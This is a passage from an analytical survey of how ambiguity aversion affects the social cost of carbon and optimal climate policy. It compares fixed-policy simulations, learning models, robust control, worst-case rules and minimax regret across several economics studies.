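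For example, if δ = 0.1%, η = 2 and μ = 1.5%, the first two terms add up to 3.1%. At ξ = 10, the ambiguity term then subtracts only 0.0015 percentage points if the models' mean growth rates have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 0.15 points if the standard deviation is 1 point.

In the runs with standard damages, both variances stay below a millionth of mean growth, so only the first two terms matter, and a higher η raises ρ and shrinks Δ. With Weitzman's damages, the spreads in growth during the twenty-second century are 10 to 100 times larger relative to the mean. Because η enters the growth term linearly but is squared in the uncertainty terms, Δ first falls as η increases and can then rise. At η = 1 the ambiguity term disappears, and the curves for ξ = 0 and ξ = 10 meet.

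The formula explains the direction of these effects better than their size. Even if the spreads were a hundred times as large, the ambiguity term would be at most about 0.3 percentage points a year. The formula also assumes a normal distribution, whereas the losses from a high climate sensitivity are skewed.

### What the simulation leaves out

Switching between the two damage functions changes the results more than anything else in the exercise, yet in each run the planner knows for certain which one is right and also knows what abatement will cost. Millner and colleagues left out tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, because the science was at an early stage and each economic model handled them differently. They also assumed that DICE describes the climate and the economy correctly and that there would be no surprises.

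The fixed schedules probably make the premium larger. Under business as usual, society keeps the same savings rate and emissions policy for 200 years, even if warming is destroying half of its output. A real government would presumably change course eventually, which would make the worst cases less bad and reduce the disagreement between models. Learning also has little value in these runs, because the planner can't act on what it learns.

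Δ also compares two whole policies, while a carbon tax depends on the damage from one more ton of CO2. A planner might therefore value the 560 ppm schedule at 45% instead of 20% and still want almost the same tax. When economists later used models to find the best policy, they generally found a much smaller effect.

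## What models that choose the policy show

If warming turns out worse than expected, governments can cut emissions faster. Jensen and Traeger, in *Pricing an Unknown Climate*, built this response into a version of DICE and found that ambiguity aversion then hardly changes the best carbon tax. They think earlier studies found large premiums because some assumed extreme ambiguity aversion and others, like Millner and colleagues, fixed the policy in advance.

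Their measure is the social cost of carbon, the present value of the damage from emitting one more ton of CO2. Under the best policy, the carbon tax equals this cost. Economists often quote the cost per ton of carbon instead. A ton of carbon makes about 3.67 tons of CO2, so $100 per ton of carbon is about $27 per ton of CO2.

### A planner who learns from the temperature

Jensen and Traeger's planner chooses consumption and emissions every year without knowing climate sensitivity, S. The planner starts with a normal distribution for S with a mean of 3 and a variance of 3, which puts about two-thirds of the probability between 1.3 and 4.7°C. This is close to the IPCC's "likely" range of 2013. Each year's temperature depends on S and on random weather, and the planner uses it to update the estimate:

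new estimate = (1 − K) × old estimate + K × the S that this year's temperature implies

The weight K lies between 0 and 1. It is larger when there is more CO2 in the air, because the effect of S then stands out more from the weather. The planner foresees all this learning and values the future with the version of the smooth rule that Klibanoff and colleagues designed for decisions over time:

V_t = max { u(c_t) + β f⁻¹( E[f(v(S))] ) }

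Here v(S) is the expected value, averaged over the weather, of everything from next year on if S is the true sensitivity. The concave function f plays the same role as φ, and E averages over the planner's current distribution for S. The planner therefore applies ordinary risk aversion to the weather and extra aversion to uncertainty about S.

Ambiguity aversion adds two factors to the formula for the social cost of carbon, which Jensen and Traeger call pessimism and prudence:

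P(S) = f′(v(S)) / E[f′(v(S))]

R = E[f′(v(S))] / f′( f⁻¹( E[f(v(S))] ) )

The pessimism factor P is the ratio of the adjusted weight in the theorem on abatement to the original weight. It gives more weight to high values of S, where welfare is low and emissions do the most damage, which raises the social cost of carbon. The prudence factor R resembles the motive for precautionary saving. When R is above one, the planner gives up more today to be better off in an uncertain future.

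In the earlier example, with expected utilities of −1 and −1.5 and ξ = 10, P is 1.97 for the bad model and 0.03 for the good one, and R is about 0.95, so prudence works slightly against abatement. Jensen and Traeger state that with their functions R always raises the social cost of carbon if the shocks to welfare average out to zero. That is true when utility is positive, but when η is above one, as in DICE, utility is negative and R can't exceed one. The slip doesn't affect their numerical results, because they solve the whole model directly. The premium is always positive in those results.

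### A premium of a few dollars

With DICE's quadratic damages, raising relative ambiguity aversion from 0 to 80 adds less than $4 to the social cost of carbon in 2015. In slides presented under the same title, Jensen and Traeger (2022) estimate the 2020 social cost of carbon at about $77 per ton of carbon without ambiguity aversion, rising by at most 8% as aversion increases to 100. The increase is close to linear, so an aversion of 10, the value in the fixed-policy simulation, adds less than 1%.

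Not knowing S matters much more than disliking the ambiguity about it. *Optimally Climate Sensitive Policy under Uncertainty & Learning* (Jensen and Traeger, 2013), a forerunner of the paper, found that uncertainty about S raises the optimal carbon tax by about 25%. *Pricing an uncertain climate* (2025) is the latest version of the ambiguity paper, and its abstract on Jensen's *Work in Progress* web page still calls the premium "very small".

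Jensen and Traeger also worked out what the planner would want if past policy had been far from the best. With a great deal of CO2 in the air and S still very uncertain, an aversion of 80 raises the social cost of carbon by almost 150%. They use this result to explain the findings of the fixed-policy studies. A government that never reacts to bad news ends up in such states whenever S is high, while one that does react will mostly avoid them. They concede that today's government should set a higher tax if future ones won't respond, but they doubt that it should do so on the assumption that better-informed successors will fail to act.

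### What the small premium depends on

The diagnosis is plausible, but the comparison with the 2013 paper doesn't separate the effect of policy flexibility from the effect of the damage function. Millner and colleagues' fixed policies gave a large premium only with Weitzman's steep damages, whereas Jensen and Traeger tried only quadratic and cubic damages. A clean test would run a fixed and a flexible policy with the same steep damages.

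Jensen and Traeger's distribution for S also has thin tails. It gives S about a 4% chance of exceeding 6°C, which is high by current standards, but less than a 1 in 30,000 chance of exceeding 10°C. Because the distribution is normal and therefore symmetric, it also gives a 4% chance that S is negative, which would mean that CO2 cools the planet. Jensen and Traeger acknowledge that fatter tails could raise the premium.

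Jensen and Traeger apply ambiguity aversion to S itself, so every difference in welfare between one value of S and another counts as ambiguity. Millner and colleagues apply it to the choice among 20 distributions, each of which already averages over S. This difference alone should have led Jensen and Traeger to find the larger effect, which makes their result more striking.

Jensen and Traeger's yearly updating has the opposite effect. The function f acts only on the difference that S makes to the planner's expected position one year later, and a single year of temperatures reveals little about S. Only a share K of the variance in next year's estimate comes from S. The rest comes from the weather, which the planner treats as ordinary risk. If K were 5%, ambiguity aversion would apply to only 5% of that variance. In the fixed-policy simulation with learning, φ instead acts on the whole disagreement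 at once. Jensen and Traeger acknowledge that evaluating the future year by year lowers the premium, but defend it because it keeps plans consistent over time. Still, slow learning may explain part of what they attribute to flexible policy. In another of their 2025 papers, on risk instead of ambiguity, they report that seemingly similar ways of modelling learning can lead to very different premiums.

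Both results could also be right, since a carbon price and the value of a whole abatement programme are different measures. Jensen and Traeger report one figure for total welfare. With quadratic damages, an aversion of 80 changes welfare by less than 0.2%, even in the bad states they plotted.

### Unknown tipping points

Ambiguity aversion adds little to the carbon tax even in a model of abrupt changes in the climate, which might seem a better case for it because nobody has any record of how often they happen. Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, modelled a planner who chooses emissions while crossing an unknown temperature threshold could permanently alter the climate, for instance by releasing large amounts of methane. The planner learns over time that temperatures the world has already reached are safe. Possible tipping points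 raise the near-term carbon tax by up to 45% in their main runs. Ambiguity aversion about the location of the threshold raises it only slightly further, and Jensen and Traeger describe the premium as moderate in a 2016 follow-up.

In theory, the effect could even be negative. Part of the cost of extra emissions is that they make crossing the threshold more likely. An ambiguity-averse planner values this part in proportion to

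[f(V_0) − f(V_1)] / f′(V_e)

where V_0 is welfare if the world stays below the threshold, V_1 is welfare if it crosses, and V_e is the sure level of welfare that the planner finds as good as the gamble. If crossing is unlikely, V_e is close to V_0, where f is relatively flat, and aversion makes the extra emissions look costlier. If crossing is almost certain, V_e is close to V_1, where f is steep, and aversion makes them look cheaper. The planner then sees less point in a small improvement to bad odds. The chance of crossing in any one year is usually low, so a small increase in the tax is what one would expect.

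### A larger effect in a model that optimises

The premium can be large even when the model chooses the policy. In *Pricing Uncertainty Induced by Climate Change*, Barnett, Brock and Hansen (2020) also let the planner choose emissions and found that uncertainty accounts for roughly half of the social cost of carbon.

Their rule is a continuous-time version of the smooth ambiguity model, interpreted differently. The planner imagines an opponent who shifts probability towards the models with the worst prospects. The opponent incurs a penalty that grows with relative entropy, which measures how far the shifted probabilities are from the original ones. A low penalty means high ambiguity aversion. Economists call this approach robust control because the planner looks for a policy that still works when the probabilities are wrong.

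In the model, warming is proportional to total emissions, but the planner doesn't know the ratio. Across climate models it averages about 1.7°C per trillion tons of carbon, with a 90% range of 0.9 to 2.5°C. Barnett and colleagues call this ratio climate sensitivity, but it is a different quantity from S. The planner is also unsure whether damages follow a mild function close to Nordhaus's or a much steeper one, and initially gives each a weight of one half. The two uncertainties compound each other, since strong warming does most harm if damages are steep.

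The "roughly half" figure comes from pricing the damage along one emissions path twice, first with the shifted probabilities and then with the original ones. It doesn't measure how much higher the tax would be than a neutral planner's, because a neutral planner would emit more. Barnett and colleagues make that comparison in a run where warming reduces economic growth instead of consumption. In that run, ambiguity aversion raises the initial social cost of carbon by 71%, from $240 to $411 per ton of carbon, and cuts initial emissions from 2.4 to 1.4 billion tons of carbon a year. They distrust the level of these numbers because the growth estimates may rely too heavily on the experience of poor, hot countries.

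Millner, Dietz and Heal assume that the planner never learns more about climate sensitivity. They justify this by the slow progress in estimating it up to the 2000s, but that justification looks less convincing since the IPCC narrowed its range in 2021. Their model also has no green technology that becomes competitive as carbon gets expensive, so cutting emissions always means giving up energy.

The planner is also very averse to ambiguity. Barnett and colleagues chose the penalty for illustration and saw no easy way to interpret its size. A rough conversion, assuming yearly steps and η of 2 or less, makes the planner in the growth run at least twice as ambiguity-averse as Jensen and Traeger's planner with a coefficient of 80. In the run with damages to consumption, the planner is at least 50 times as averse. Yet the shifted probabilities don't look absurd. In the consumption run, the weight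 on the mild damage function stays at 50% for the first 50 years and falls to 42% after a century. A planner who compares models only one short step ahead sees so little difference between them that even a coefficient of 80 is less extreme than it sounds.

### Worst-case rules as unlimited aversion

Other studies use Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst-case rule, which is the limit of the smooth rule as ambiguity aversion grows. With the power function for φ and η = 2, the smooth rule treats a policy as equivalent to a sure utility of

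−[ Σ p_m (−EU_m)^(1+ξ) ]^(1/(1+ξ))

As ξ rises, the largest term dominates the sum, and the root removes the effect of its weight. Suppose one model gives −1 and another gives −1.5, and the planner thinks the second has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. At ξ = 10 the sure equivalent is still about −1.00. At ξ = 100 it is −1.31, and in the limit it is −1.5, as it would be if the second model had a weight of one half.

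Under the worst-case rule, the planner's beliefs matter only in determining which models are in the set. Jensen and Traeger could not sensibly apply this rule to their model, because a normal distribution allows any value of S, however bad. Someone must first decide which possibilities to leave out, and that decision determines how cautious the policy is.

Olijslagers and van Wijnbergen (2024), in *Discounting the Future*, make this decision explicit. In their model, warming causes sudden disasters that destroy part of consumption. In one version, each degree of warming adds 4% to the yearly chance of a disaster, and a disaster destroys 1.6% of consumption on average. In the other, disasters are half as frequent and twice as large. The planner considers all models within a fixed entropy distance of the best estimate and uses the worst of them. In the version with frequent disasters, this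 worst model makes disasters 30% more common and raises the average loss to 2.1%. Someone trying to tell the worst model from the best estimate after watching the economy for 100 years would be wrong about 32% of the time. The worst case is therefore fairly moderate, even though the rule corresponds to infinite ambiguity aversion.

Olijslagers and van Wijnbergen price a ton of carbon under business as usual rather than letting the planner choose the policy, so their figures are not optimal taxes. They also use Epstein–Zin preferences, which separate risk aversion from the willingness to shift consumption over time, whereas η combines them. The table gives the social cost of carbon in dollars per ton of carbon.

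| Disasters | Willingness to shift consumption | Risk aversion only | With ambiguity aversion | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, small | 1 | 191 | 338 | 77% |
| Rare, large | 1 | 209 | 381 | 82% |
| Frequent, small | 1.5 (main case) | 360 | 599 | 66% |
| Rare, large | 1.5 (main case) | 392 | 664 | 69% |

The increase is smaller in the main case because ambiguity aversion there also raises the discount rate, which partly offsets the direct effect. Most of the direct effect comes from the planner acting as if the worst model were true. In the version with frequent disasters, that model's expected yearly loss is about 72% higher than the best estimate's, so the planner will pay about that much more. Olijslagers and van Wijnbergen acknowledge that the worst-case rule contributes to the size of their result and that less aversion would shrink it.

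They also added ambiguity about S. If the permitted distance from the best estimate stays the same, the social cost of carbon rises only about 5%, from $599 to $631. In the worst model, S is now 31% higher but disasters are only 5% more frequent at a given temperature, because both changes count toward the same permitted distance. If that distance is 50% larger, the social cost of carbon rises to $697. Most of their premium therefore comes from ambiguity about damages, which Millner and colleagues had left out.

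### Minimax regret

Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) reach the most drastic recommendation by using a different rule. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, they apply minimax regret, which selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the gap between the welfare a policy achieves under a given model and the most that any policy could achieve under that model. If a model predicts disaster whatever governments do, the worst-case rule ranks policies by that model alone, but minimax regret gives the model little influence because all policies do about equally badly under it.

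Rennels and colleagues combined five socioeconomic scenarios, two climate models, two versions of abatement costs and five damage functions into 100 model structures. They computed the best policy for each structure and tested each policy under every structure. The policy with the smallest maximum regret cuts net CO2 emissions to zero in 2050 and removes CO2 from the air after that. Under this policy, warming peaks at 2.2°C on average across the structures, compared with 2.6°C across all the policies. A policy that maximises average welfare, weighting every structure equally, reaches net zero nearly thirty years later.

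The result depends mainly on damages and socioeconomic paths. Regret is highest where warming permanently slows economic growth and where governments planned for a low-emissions future that didn't happen. Emitting about 500 billion tons of carbon too much causes on average four times as much regret as emitting that much too little, and its largest regret is about fifteen times as high. Rennels and colleagues average over the uncertain parameters inside each climate model, so disagreement about S has little effect on the result.

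It is less clear that aversion to regret explains the thirty years. Rennels and colleagues also picked the policy with the lowest average regret, and it too reaches zero in 2050. Average regret is a constant minus average welfare, so this policy has the highest average welfare of the 100. The much slower equal-weight policy also maximises average welfare, but Rennels and colleagues optimised it freely, while each of the 100 was tailored to a single structure. The gap in dates thus seems to come largely from the limited list of candidates.

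The policies also never adjust to new information, and Jensen and Traeger would expect this to exaggerate the case for early caution. Rennels and colleagues also consider only a narrow range of uncertainty about abatement costs, which can favour less abatement. Both of their cost versions come from DICE and differ mainly in whether net removal of CO2 becomes possible in 2050 or only in 2100. They found few other cost functions that would fit their framework.
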